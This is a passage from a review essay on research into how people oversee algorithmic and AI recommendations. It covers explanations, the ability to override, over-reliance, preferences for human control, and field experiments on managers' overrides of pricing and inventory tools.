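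Higher trust may also come with worse decisions. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to classify prices with help from an AI, and varied whether participants saw which features had influenced each recommendation. They called a switch from a correct first answer to a wrong recommendation a negative consultation, and a switch from a wrong first answer to a correct recommendation a positive consultation.

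Explanations had opposing effects on negative consultations, in which people adopt the AI's mistakes. They directly reduced these consultations by making the AI seem more transparent. But they also increased trust in the AI's competence and led people to hold it more responsible for the decision, and both were associated with more negative consultations. The researchers found no comparable effects on positive consultations.

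The same user could experience both effects. An explanation showing that pricing software has counted a cancelled conference may help a manager reject the recommended price. But a detailed explanation may also make the software look competent, so that she checks its other prices less carefully. Westphal's account concerns differences between users, whereas these two effects could produce mixed results even if all users were alike.

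The evidence for trust and responsibility is weaker than that for the overall effect of explanations, because the experimenters randomly assigned only the explanations. People who already tended to accept advice uncritically may also have been more likely to rate the AI as competent. To test whether trust leads people to adopt the AI's mistakes, an experimenter would have to change trust separately, for example by varying the AI's stated accuracy.

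### Mixed effects of explanations in recent experiments

Other recent experiments suggest that the effect of an explanation depends on when people receive it and whether they read it. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had participants try to avoid collisions at sea in a simulation, with help from an imperfect automated aid. In their first experiment, some participants learned from the instructions which attributes of the task the aid used to make its recommendations. This increased compliance and improved performance.

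Participants received this explanation before the task, so they did not have to study it while deciding what to do. That may have spared them some of the complexity that Westphal and colleagues found. If so, repeating the explanation with every recommendation should reduce the benefit.

An explanation can also fail because people pay little attention to it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), the researchers assumed that participants would look at all the AI's explanations and read them in detail, but found that they did not. So when explanations have no effect in an experiment, it is hard to know whether people found them unhelpful or didn't read them. Recording how long each explanation stays on screen, or asking a question about it afterwards, would help distinguish the two.

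Explanations may demand too much mental effort even from people who read them. Cau (2025) notes that studies of people and AI rarely measure cognitive load, and only 15 of the 107 studies in Reinhard and colleagues' review did so. It is therefore hard to tell whether extra mental effort explains the disappointing results. Reinhard and colleagues found that most experiments on acceptance reported a benefit from explanations, but others found none. When the AI's accuracy was low or moderate, explanations did not increase trust or even reduced it. Lower trust may be desirable in those cases, since users have good reason to doubt an inaccurate system.

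Explanations have mixed effects on compliance. Control has had more consistent effects in these experiments, but it doesn't help users work out which recommendations to change. The hotel manager needs to be able to change the £140 price and to see that the software has counted a cancelled conference.

An experimenter could test whether the combination works by giving people control, explanations, both or neither, and including some recommendations with mistakes that the explanations reveal. If the two techniques complement each other, people with both should correct many more of these mistakes than people with control alone, without making more changes to correct recommendations.

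## Experiments on whether people correct the right errors

Control over recommendations improves decisions only if people use it mainly on wrong recommendations. Suppose an insurance assessor and her claims software disagree about whether to pay each of 100 claims, and the software is right in 60 cases. Her employer then redesigns the screen. The table shows what she does with the recommendations before and after the redesign.

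| | Recommendation right (60 claims) | Recommendation wrong (40 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| She follows it | Correct use: 40 before, 42 after | Over-reliance: 10 before, 28 after |
| She rejects it | Under-reliance: 20 before, 18 after | Correct override: 30 before, 12 after |

With the new screen, she follows the recommendation on 70 claims instead of 50, but her correct decisions fall from 70 to 54 because 18 of the 20 extra recommendations she follows are wrong. For yes-or-no decisions, a rise in compliance lowers accuracy whenever more than half of the extra recommendations people follow are wrong. This can happen even if the software is right most of the time.

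If the software had settled all 100 claims itself, 60 decisions would have been correct. The assessor did better than that with the old screen, when she made 30 correct overrides and 20 mistaken ones, but not with the new screen. Outperforming the software gets harder as it becomes more accurate. If it were right about 90 of the 100 claims, she would have to reject wrong recommendations at nine times the rate at which she rejected right ones to match its accuracy.

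### Adjustments compared with full delegation

Forecasts are rarely exactly right, so the equivalent question is whether people make the biggest changes where the errors are largest. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested this with the student-score task and Dietvorst and colleagues' statistical model. Their 292 participants in Zurich, just over half of them students at the technical university ETH, each predicted 20 scores. Before every block of five, participants chose to receive estimates from either the model or a person who had done the task earlier. The researchers selected human estimates within two percentiles of the model's and told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

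The experiment randomly assigned 108 people to full delegation, in which the chosen source's estimate automatically became their prediction. The other 184 saw the estimate already filled in and could either leave it or replace it with any figure.

Under full delegation, participants chose the algorithm over the equally accurate person 66% of the time. The ability to adjust raised this share by seven percentage points. Control had a much larger effect on uptake in the earlier experiments, but people there could refuse the model and forecast alone. Here participants had to choose one of the two sources, and those with control could adjust either one. Dietvorst and colleagues had found that control made people more willing to use both an algorithm's forecasts and another person's, so control should have little effect on the choice between the two.

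Predictions missed by 18.0 percentiles on average when people could adjust them and by 17.4 under full delegation (p = 0.04), a loss of 0.6 percentiles, or about 3%. People in the full-delegation group submitted nearly identical estimates without changing them, some from the model and some from a person. The experiment had no group that predicted without help, so it doesn't show whether adjusted recommendations are better or worse than unaided judgement.

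Participants changed 63% of the estimates, by about 11 percentiles each time. The researchers compared how participants treated the least accurate quarter of estimates, which missed by at least 26 percentiles, with how they treated the rest.

| | Smaller errors | Errors of 26 percentiles or more |
|---|---|---|
| Share of estimates that participants changed | 64% | 60% |
| Average size of a change, in percentiles | 11.3 | 9.6 |

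Participants adjusted the worst estimates slightly less often than the others, and by smaller amounts. Even a 9.6-percentile change in the right direction would leave an error of at least 16 percentiles.

But participants had no good way to find the large errors. They saw the same nine facts about each student as the model used, so they couldn't identify a student who did far better than those facts suggested. They were also less likely to change very high or very low estimates. If many of the large errors were among these, participants may have left them alone because the estimates were extreme, not because they misjudged the students. The experiment shows what to expect from reviewers who have no information beyond the model's inputs, and Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that expertise and additional information could change the result.

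The researchers also checked whether people supervise a source better if they have chosen it. Participants in the group that could adjust estimates received them from the source they had not chosen 40% of the time, and their adjustments were no less accurate in those cases.

Participants treated the algorithm's estimates slightly differently from the other person's. The researchers' own summary, *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs, states that people were less likely to adjust the algorithm's estimates. The paper, however, reports that they adjusted both about equally often but changed the other person's by nearly one percentile more. The two sets of estimates were almost identical, so larger errors can't explain the larger changes.

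### The effect of the alternative

In the earlier student-score and bike-rental experiments, by contrast, control improved average accuracy, mainly because it led some people who would otherwise have forecast badly on their own to use the model. The table shows this by putting Sele and Chugunova's errors into the earlier calculation. It uses the uptake rates from the online student-score experiment (47% for a fixed model and 71% for one with a ten-percentile cap) and again assumes that unaided people miss by 25 percentiles.

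| Situation | Average error without control | Average error with control |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has to use the model | 17.4 | 18.0 |
| People may decline the model and forecast alone | 0.47 × 17.4 + 0.53 × 25 = 21.4 | 0.71 × 18.0 + 0.29 × 25 = 20.0 |

The same adjustments add 0.6 percentiles of error in the first situation, but in the second, control reduces the average error by 1.4.

In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, participants who did not choose the algorithm received an equally accurate estimate from a person, so higher uptake of the algorithm could not improve their predictions. H therefore equals A in the inequality p1(H − J) > p0(H − A), and control helps only if people's adjustments improve on the estimates they receive.

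The researchers conclude that having a human in the loop may be undesirable as a default for every decision, and that the right balance between uptake and accuracy depends on the case. Most of their participants still wanted human oversight. When asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, from 0 (never) to 100 (always), participants answered 75 on average.

### Giving one's own judgement first

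Reviewers might catch more errors if they had to commit to an answer before seeing the recommendation. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), which reports two online experiments in which people judged whether defendants were guilty. In each case, all the witness testimonies supported the same verdict, so the researchers could count answers as right or wrong. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and contradicted the testimonies in a third of the cases.

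One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgement. The other group gave their own judgement first, then saw the rating and confirmed or modified it. In the first experiment, 150 people judged whether the probability of guilt was high, medium or low in three cases, and the AI was wrong about the last one.

| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI's rating first |
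|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Decision to confirm or modify the AI's rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

Only one of the groups had seen the AI's wrong rating when they gave their own judgement, so the large gap in the first row shows how much harm that rating did. Evidence that judging first leads to better supervision would have to come from the second row, where the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Among the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the AI's rating and only 32 were right afterwards, so at least 17 abandoned a correct answer they had already committed to.

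Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the wrong rating outright, but the reported figures imply that another 67 chose "medium", which was also wrong. A measure of compliance would count those 67 as having resisted the AI. When a decision has more than two possible answers, people can reject a wrong recommendation and still choose a wrong answer.

The second experiment had 260 participants and clearer testimonies, and the AI was wrong about three of the nine cases. Among people who judged the cases before seeing the AI's ratings, 31.3% were right about all three when they confirmed or modified those ratings, compared with 29.5% of those who saw the ratings first. Seeing the ratings again moved people's own judgements towards the AI's mistakes. When the testimonies indicated innocence but the AI had suggested guilt, people who had seen its rating put the probability of guilt at 28 out of 100 on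 average, compared with 18 among those who had not yet seen it.

Seeing a correct rating first could also help people. In the first experiment, 63.2% of those who saw the AI's ratings first judged both other cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who made their own judgements first. In the second experiment, which used a more sensitive scale for people's own judgements, there was no significant difference.

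Participants in both experiments were much more willing to reject the AI's rating than officials appear to be. The researchers based their procedure on RisCanvi, a system that assesses the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, and they cite a report that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. This difference may be partly because the testimonies left little doubt about the right answer, whereas officials lack such clear evidence of what a prisoner will do after release.

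### Judging the model's accuracy and one's own

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, obtained a more favourable result for judging first. They recruited 1,156 people on Mechanical Turk to predict whether defendants released before trial would be rearrested or miss their court date, and 732 to predict whether borrowers would default. Each person saw 40 real cases and gave a probability for each, in steps of ten percentage points. The researchers scored every prediction as follows:

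score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For example, a prediction of 40% (0.4) for a borrower who repays the loan scores 0.84. The table gives average scores for the model and for four of the six groups.

| Design | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| People without the model | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People shown the model's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
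| People who predicted first, then saw the model's prediction and could revise | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| People shown the model's prediction and, afterwards, the outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Among the groups that had the model's help, people who made their own prediction before seeing the model's scored best, though they still did worse than the model alone. Even their first predictions were better than those of people who never saw the model. Green and Chen suggest that seeing the model's predictions for earlier cases had trained them to assess later cases. Agudo's participants judged at most nine cases, so they had much less chance to learn from the AI.

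About 32% of the defendants in the sample were rearrested or missed court. Someone who ignored every profile and entered 30% each time would have scored about 0.78, nearly the same as the best group of people. Doing the same for borrowers would have scored about 0.81. The model may therefore have helped people mainly by showing them how common these outcomes are, and much less by helping them tell one defendant from another.

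Feedback on outcomes made predictions worse. After seeing the first outcome, many people shifted towards predictions of 0% and 100%, as if they had been asked what would happen rather than how likely it was. The scoring rule heavily penalizes predictions that are certain and wrong.

At the end, participants rated how confident they were in their own decisions and how accurate they thought the model was. More confident people did not perform better in any of the five designs that included the model, and in two of the borrower groups they performed worse. Everyone worked with the same model, but its predictions were more accurate for some people's 40 cases than for others'. In three of the ten groups, people gave the model higher ratings when it had done worse, and in the other seven there was no clear relationship between its ratings and its accuracy.

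Most participants had little basis for these ratings because they never learned the outcomes. But people who saw the outcome of every case could not judge the model's accuracy either.

Green and Chen also tested whether people relied more on the model's better predictions than on its worse ones. People did so in only one of the ten groups, and in three groups they relied less on the better predictions. The test was demanding because the score for a single prediction depends heavily on luck. For example, 30% may be the best possible estimate of a borrower's risk of default, even if the borrower then defaults. People might still recognise broader patterns in a model's errors, such as unreliable predictions for first-time borrowers.

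People's departures from the model also varied with the defendant's race, which participants could see but the model did not use. When the model predicted a higher risk than people without it did on average, participants who saw its prediction gave it a weight of 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. In effect, they resisted predictions of higher risk mainly when the defendant was white. Having participants make their own prediction first reduced this gap from 0.38 to 0.07, which is a stronger argument for the procedure than its small effect on accuracy.

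### How often people accept wrong advice and reject right advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake. It compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was equally likely to be right or wrong.

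The table covers the easier trials with AI recommendations, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of all these trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to wrong advice, as an estimated share of trials with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to right advice, as a share of all these trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

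Kahn and colleagues call the last row algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice. The numbers probably don't support this. The row is based on 1,592 trials for the public and 516 for the cadets, which is roughly every easier trial with AI advice. It therefore appears to include trials in which the person had already answered correctly and the AI agreed, so keeping that answer did not mean rejecting advice.

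The advice was right in about half of the trials, so if cadets received right advice and kept their first answer in 45% of all trials, they kept it in about 90% of the trials with right advice. They had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in untimed practice rounds. If they did nearly as well in the experiment, then in most of their supposed rejections their first answer already agreed with the advice.

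This also casts doubt on the finding that cadets were as averse to correct advice as the public. The public identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, so cadets probably began with the right answer more often and had fewer chances to reject correct advice. If they reached the same total, probably more of their trials were agreements. The rate at which they rejected correct advice could therefore differ considerably from the public's, but the published totals are not detailed enough to show by how much.

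The rates for wrong advice have the opposite problem, because they include trials in which the person started out wrong and the AI agreed, so there was no correct answer to abandon. If participants started out right as often as in the practice rounds, about 35% of the public and 11% of the cadets gave up a correct answer when the AI contradicted it. These rough estimates suggest that the public's over-reliance was worse than the headline figure of 9.0% implies.

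The cadets' advantage in resisting wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, knowledge and experience of AI, attitudes to AI, age and sex. The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the advantage. But the cadets were volunteers from one course, surveyed in 2025, whereas the public survey was carried out in several countries in 2022. The comparison can't separate the effect of training from these other differences.

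Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested (8.5% of the time) as when it was described as still being tested (4.6%). The researchers treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Favoring tested sources would be sensible in the field, but it didn't help in the experiment, because the sources described as tested were right no more often than the others.

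A system that is wrong half of the time is also much less accurate than one an army would want to use. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Soldiers may therefore accept a larger share of a more accurate system's mistakes, although it would make fewer.

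### Overconfidence and bad overrides

People who overrate their own judgement would be expected to reject too much good advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this with 249 people, who answered multiple-choice logic questions, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The questions came in sets of six, and the AI was right about four in each set. After each set, participants estimated how many they had answered correctly. Those who overestimated their results relied less on the AI than others.

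This may be weaker evidence than it seems that overconfidence causes bad overrides, because rejecting good advice can itself make someone look overconfident. Suppose two people each believe they got five questions right. One follows the AI's good advice and gets five, while the other rejects it and gets three. The second counts as overestimating by two, even though both were equally confident. Measuring confidence before the advice appeared would avoid this problem.

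The researchers also gave some participants a tutorial that showed them their mistakes and explained them. This made people's estimates of their own performance more accurate. Appropriate reliance increased among those who had overestimated themselves, but the researchers describe the improvement as limited and not statistically significant. Among those who had underestimated themselves, appropriate reliance and performance got significantly worse, perhaps because they learned they were better than they had thought and began to reject more of the AI's advice. Giving everyone in an organisation the same tutorial could therefore reduce bad overrides by some people and increase them by others.

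Control itself may increase confidence without improving judgement. Sele and Chugunova's participants rated their confidence in their predictions at 48 out of 100 when they could adjust them and 41 when they could not, although the adjusted predictions were slightly less accurate. Choosing between the two designs by users' confidence would therefore have favoured the less accurate one.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI expressed. The effect continued after the AI was gone, and immediate feedback reduced it but did not remove it. A system that always sounds certain could therefore make users more confident in their own judgements, including when they overrule it.

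People who trust their own judgement too little make the opposite mistake. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer questions. When they had access to AI advice, which was usually wrong, they almost never declined. In the experiments that didn't reward accuracy, they answered more questions than people without the AI but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. When accuracy earned money, participants asked for advice less often, declined somewhat more often and gave more accurate answers, but they still declined far less often than people without the AI.

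## What people say they would trade for control

The experiments described so far gave people some kind of control and recorded how they used it. To learn how much people would give up for control, researchers ask them to choose between systems that differ in both control and results. For example, an investor might choose between an app that promises high returns but trades without asking her and one that promises lower returns but waits for her approval.

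### How a conjoint experiment works

If every app that offered control also earned less, it would be hard to tell from people's choices how much each feature mattered. A conjoint experiment avoids this problem by describing each option with several features and setting each feature at random. On average, options with control are then no better or worse in other respects than options without it, so if people choose them more often, control must be the reason.

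Suppose a retailer's staff repeatedly choose between two forecasting tools. Each tool has an average error of 10% or 20%, and either lets users change its forecasts or doesn't. The invented figures below show how often staff choose each kind of tool when it is offered.

| | Error of 10% | Error of 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change forecasts | 75% | 45% | 60% |
| Users cannot change forecasts | 55% | 25% | 40% |
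| Average | 65% | 35% | |

Control raises the share by 20 percentage points, from 40% to 60%. Halving the error raises it by 30 points, from 35% to 65%. Researchers call each of these increases an average marginal component effect.

The effects depend on which levels the researchers choose. If the two error rates had been 10% and 11%, accuracy would have mattered much less to the staff's choices, and control would have looked like the more important feature.

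The effects also don't show what most people want. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, note that an average effect can even go against the majority's preference. Suppose 60 of 100 staff like control but care more about accuracy, so control decides their choice only when both tools have the same error. The other 40 dislike control so much that they avoid it whenever they can. If the two tools always differ in at least one feature, control lowers the average share of staff who choose a tool by about seven percentage points, even though most staff like control.

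### Control against profit or a better match

Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, used a simplified version of this method. Each participant compared one human expert with one algorithm and rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The researchers randomly varied the benefits each option promised and whether it left the final decision to the participant, which gave 16 possible pairs.

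In one experiment, people imagined investing 10% of their monthly income, with an estimated profit of 3% or 21%. With control, they would receive advice and could refuse to transfer the money, whereas without control the money would leave their bank account automatically. Another experiment repeated this with £1 of real money. In the last experiment, people imagined that a dating service would pick someone for them to meet, with an accuracy of 75% or 95%. The abstract gives a total of 841 participants, but the samples reported for the three experiments add up to 631.

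The table shows how far each feature moved preferences towards the option that had it. The last two columns give the share of the variation in ratings that the features explain.

| Experiment | Higher benefits (algorithm, expert) | Control (algorithm, expert) | Variation explained by benefits | Variation explained by control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 2.40, 2.13 | 0.50, 0.67 | 46% | 3% |
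| Investment of £1 | 2.04, 1.85 | Not significant | 46% | 0.5% |
| Imagined dating | 1.30, 1.21 | 1.70, 1.69 | 18% | 28% |

When people imagined investing, higher profit mattered about four times as much as control. Adding up the effects gives a rating of roughly 5.4 for a choice between an algorithm that earns 21% without asking the investor and an expert who earns 3% but lets the investor decide. This suggests most people would give up control for that much extra profit.

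In dating, control mattered more than accuracy. Schaap and colleagues conclude that the trade-off depends on the context, but the experiments also differed in the size of the benefits. The higher profit was seven times the lower one, whereas the better dating match was only about a quarter more accurate. With profits of 9% and 11%, control might have outweighed profit in investing too.

They also conclude that control is unimportant when real money is at stake, which goes further than the evidence allows. Their analysis implies that control changed ratings by about 0.3 points for the algorithm and 0.1 for the expert, with a margin of error of about 0.4 on each, so a modest effect remains possible. The control was also of little practical use, because people could only go ahead with the investment or cancel it and keep their £1, and they knew nothing about the investment that would give them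 a reason to cancel.

### Whether any dislike of algorithms remains

The human expert and the algorithm offered the same benefits and control on average, so an average rating of 4 would mean no overall preference between them. The average was 3.75 for the imagined investment and 4.09 for the real one, and neither differed significantly from 4. For dating it was 3.5, a significant preference for the human expert.

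Schaap and colleagues call this preference slight, but it was stronger when the expert and the algorithm offered the same degree of control, with an average of 3.1, or 0.9 points on the human side of neutral. That is about two-thirds of the effect of raising the algorithm's accuracy from 75% to 95%. When only one offered control, people generally preferred that one, with an average of 5.55 if it was the algorithm and 2.22 if it was the expert. In dating, some dislike of algorithms remained, but people would choose an algorithm that let them decide over a human who didn't.

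The same three researchers had published similar experiments in 2023, with 1,192 participants. They found that people's acceptance of a decision depended on its benefits and on having control, and very little on whether a human or an algorithm made it. Only two of six comparisons between the human and the algorithm were significant, and both showed a small preference for the human.

Control mattered more than benefits in the two investment experiments from 2023 and less in the dating experiment, the reverse of the 2025 results. In the investment experiments, control raised acceptance by 0.83 and 0.72 points on a seven-point scale, while increasing the profit from 2% to 20% raised it by 0.64 and 0.49. In the dating experiment, control raised acceptance by 0.94 points and a better match raised it by 1.14.

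The difference between the high and low profits was 18 percentage points in both years, so it can't explain the reversal in investing. A more likely explanation is that participants in 2023 read about only one decision-maker and had nothing to compare it to. Many people don't know whether 2% is a poor return until they see 20% beside it, but they don't need a comparison to dislike losing control of their own money. If so, control should matter more to a customer whose bank offers her a single automated service than to one using a price-comparison website. In dating, the reversal may be partly due to the difference in quality between the matches, which fell from 35 points to 20.

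Weak evidence from 2023 suggests that control can remove a dislike of algorithms. In one of the investment experiments, people without control rated the algorithm lower than the human as a decision-maker (4.29 against 5.07), but people with control rated them almost equally (5.23 and 5.37). This was the only significant result among 18 tests of whether the difference between human and algorithm depended on control or benefits, and chance alone would produce about one.

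### People affected by the decision

In the investment and dating scenarios, the person who might have control would also live with the result. At work these are often different people. A recruiter may be able to overrule hiring software, but this gives the applicant no control. She may still care whether a human makes the decision, or whether she can challenge it.

Wang and colleagues asked 1,919 American job seekers which of two hiring systems they would rather have evaluate them. Each person made eight of these choices, and the systems varied randomly on six features.

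| Feature | Effect on how often people chose the system, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% of qualified applicants to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| A human reviews rejections on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
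| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

Applicants valued having a human involved about as much as a large cut in wrongful rejections. They saw most of this benefit even in systems where AI screens applications first and no human sees the ones it rejects. Some people may have assumed that a human would catch errors despite the stated error rate, in which case their preference for a human was partly a preference for accuracy.

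The researchers tested whether applicants value the right to a review only because it can correct mistakes. Suppose a review reverses half of all wrongful rejections. A qualified applicant then has a 5% chance of being saved by a review if the system wrongly rejects 10% of such applicants, and a 15% chance if it wrongly rejects 30%. If correcting mistakes were all that mattered, people should have valued reviews more in systems with more errors, but the effect varied by no more than three percentage points. This fits the procedural-fairness account, in which people want a say for its own sake. However, the researchers did not tell participants how often reviews succeed, and few participants probably made this calculation.

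*Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023), from the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods, examines how people judge public authorities' use of automation in decisions about citizens. Each of 1,598 Americans read about one of four procedures for deciding where to send police patrols, whom to admit to a school and where to settle refugees, then rated its fairness and accuracy from 1 to 7.

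| Procedure | Fairness | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A human decides without a computer | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A human decides, and always analyses the case as well as the computer | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A human decides, but usually relies on the computer's analysis alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The computer decides, and no human can override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Human involvement made automated decisions seem fairer, though the differences were small and participants rated even the fully automated procedure on the fair side of the scale. They rated a human who usually relied on the computer as slightly fairer than the computer alone, and not significantly less fair than a human working without a computer. An authority could therefore make automated decisions seem slightly fairer by adding an official who rarely examines a case.

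Perceived accuracy partly explains why people preferred high human involvement to a human working alone. It doesn't explain why they liked full automation least, since they thought the computer alone was about as accurate as the human alone. With high involvement, a person and a computer both analysed every case, so participants may have been rewarding the extra work. The study didn't test a procedure in which two computers analysed each case independently, which would have shown whether a second analysis seems fairer even when no human does it.

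An authority can also make automated decisions seem fairer without involving a human. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024), 4,250 Germans read official letters about a refugee's request to move, a daycare place and a university application. Some letters carried an official's signature, while others stated that the decision was fully automated. Participants rated the signed decisions about 0.4 points fairer on a seven-point scale.

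The researchers also varied the reasons given in the letters. A reason specific to the case, such as that none of the mother's chosen daycare centres had a free place, raised the fairness ratings of automated decisions by more than a point and reduced the gap between human and automated decisions to about 0.2 points. The researchers estimated that people considered an automated decision with such a reason about 0.6 points fairer than a human decision with no reason. Even stating only that the decision followed the applicable regulations helped a little.

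### The price of control in practice

These choices leave out the profit an investor could lose by overruling the algorithm, which may be the largest drawback of control. In the investment scenario, an algorithm's stated profit of 21% stays the same whether or not the investor can overrule it, but in reality overruling it would change her profit. If she cancelled every investment that made her nervous and earned 15%, control would have reduced her profit by six percentage points. She might not notice the loss, since control made Sele and Chugunova's participants more confident but not more accurate.

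Control also takes time, which a survey doesn't require people to give up. Someone can say in a few seconds that they would like to approve every investment, but approving 40 a month is a regular chore. Even an investor who sincerely wanted the final say might soon approve them all without reading them.

Evidence on whether stated preferences predict behaviour is mixed. Schaap and colleagues cite research by Hainmueller and colleagues suggesting that conjoint experiments can reproduce real choices, but they also cite a 2023 study by Himmelstein and Budescu, which found that preferring human or algorithmic advice did not predict whether or how people used it. Being able to adjust forecasts also raised uptake when people's pay depended on their choice, which suggests that they do want control. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), an experiment with 287 participants, likewise found that people preferred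 AI teammates that deferred to them and let them contribute meaningfully.

Fairness ratings are also limited because people rate the procedure they read about, which officials may not follow. A school board might promise that a person will review every application, then rely more on the computer's scores as applications increase. Parents who had heard only the promise would probably still rate the procedure as fair.

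## Field evidence from firms, courts and child protection

Participants in the earlier experiments mostly judged strangers' test scores, incomes or job applications, and mistakes usually had little consequence for them. Pricing managers, child-protection workers and judges decide similar cases every week, often have information that the system lacks, and may be held responsible for a bad decision. Studies of their work can show whether control is more useful to experts. But employers rarely give or withdraw control at random, so some of these studies measure its effect much better than others.

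The systems are forecasting, optimisation and risk-scoring tools, ranging from sales-forecasting models of the 1980s to tools from about 2023. Staff saw a forecast, price, list or score, but could not ask the tool about it as they might ask a current AI assistant.

### Price changes that a retailer blocked at random

In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) measured the value of overrides at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer where three of the four researchers worked. They let staff override the pricing algorithm as usual, then blocked a random selection of the overrides. The algorithm sets a discount of between 0% and 70% for each product in each country. Category managers, who specialise in a narrow range such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override it with a lower price but not a higher one. The discount they choose applies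 in every country.

These overrides covered about 7% of daily prices and accounted for 15% of revenue but only 7% of profit. The products that managers discounted therefore earned less than half as much profit per euro of sales as the rest. Managers may intervene mainly where a product is selling badly and would have earned little anyway, so this gap doesn't show that the discounts were mistakes. Blocking overrides at random solves this problem by making the blocked and unblocked products alike on average. The researchers randomised whole clusters of similar products, so that a higher price on one coat would not just send customers to a close substitute in the comparison group.

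The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. To limit commercial risk, the company included only the half of managers' overrides that looked worst in advance. It ranked them by comparing its predicted profit margins at the manager's price and the algorithm's price. The second experiment lasted 13 days, covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked overrides regardless of quality. The table shows the effects on products that managers had tried to discount.

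| Effect of blocking | First experiment (worst half of overrides) | Second experiment (all overrides) |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 30% higher | 14% higher |
| Units sold | 65% lower | 39% lower |
| Revenue | 60% lower | 38% lower |
| Profit | 237% higher | No significant change |

A hypothetical example shows how profit could rise so much while sales fell sharply. A jacket costs the company €96.50. At €100, the company sells 100 jackets and makes a profit of €350. At €130, it sells 35 and makes about €1,170, an increase of 235%. Percentage increases this large are possible when the discounted products were earning very little to begin with.

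In the second experiment, Huelden and colleagues also split the overrides into a better and a worse half by predicted quality. Blocking the better half reduced profit. Blocking the worse half appeared to raise profit, but the increase was not statistically significant. The managers follow fashion closely and can spot a trend before it appears in the sales data. But they apply one discount everywhere, so a price that clears unwanted stock in one country may be needlessly low in another where the product is selling well.

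Zalando could therefore gain by blocking only the overrides that it predicts will do badly. Unlike a cap, this filter allows large changes. But it depends on the same kind of forecast that a manager may be trying to correct. If she knows that a style has gone out of fashion and the forecast doesn't reflect this, the filter may predict good sales at full price and block her discount. The experiments show that the filter works on average, but it could still block good overrides in rare cases like hers.

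Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount. The company still has to sell the jackets that did not sell at €130, perhaps at a deeper discount in the spring, so the short-term profit may overstate the benefit of blocking. The managers in the first experiment did not know it was taking place, so they had no reason to change how they worked. If Zalando permanently blocked half of their proposals, they might put less effort into finding products to discount, as Athey and colleagues' theory of decision authority would predict.

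### Keeping products that a tool would remove

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha report a similar mixture of good and bad overrides at a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's tool flagged products for removal from particular stores, and its merchants could decide to keep them. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer randomly chose 15% of the stores to follow the tool and let the merchants' decisions stand in the others.

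Merchants' overrides of the tool's recommendations reduced profitability by 5.77%. The overrides lowered profits on mature and declining products but raised them on products whose sales were still growing. Per product per store, following the tool lost roughly two to four times as much profit on growing products as it gained on mature or declining ones. The overall loss from overrides therefore implies that growing products were a small minority of those the tool recommended removing.

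A likely explanation is that past sales are a poor guide to demand for a growing product. A part for a recent car model may have sold little because few of those cars have needed repairs yet. A merchant who knows how many of the cars are on the road can expect demand to rise. The retailer could get most of the benefit of merchants' knowledge by letting them overrule the tool only for growing products. This would be simpler than Zalando's filter, and merchants would know in advance which decisions they could overrule.

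### Why Zara's managers ignored a profitable tool

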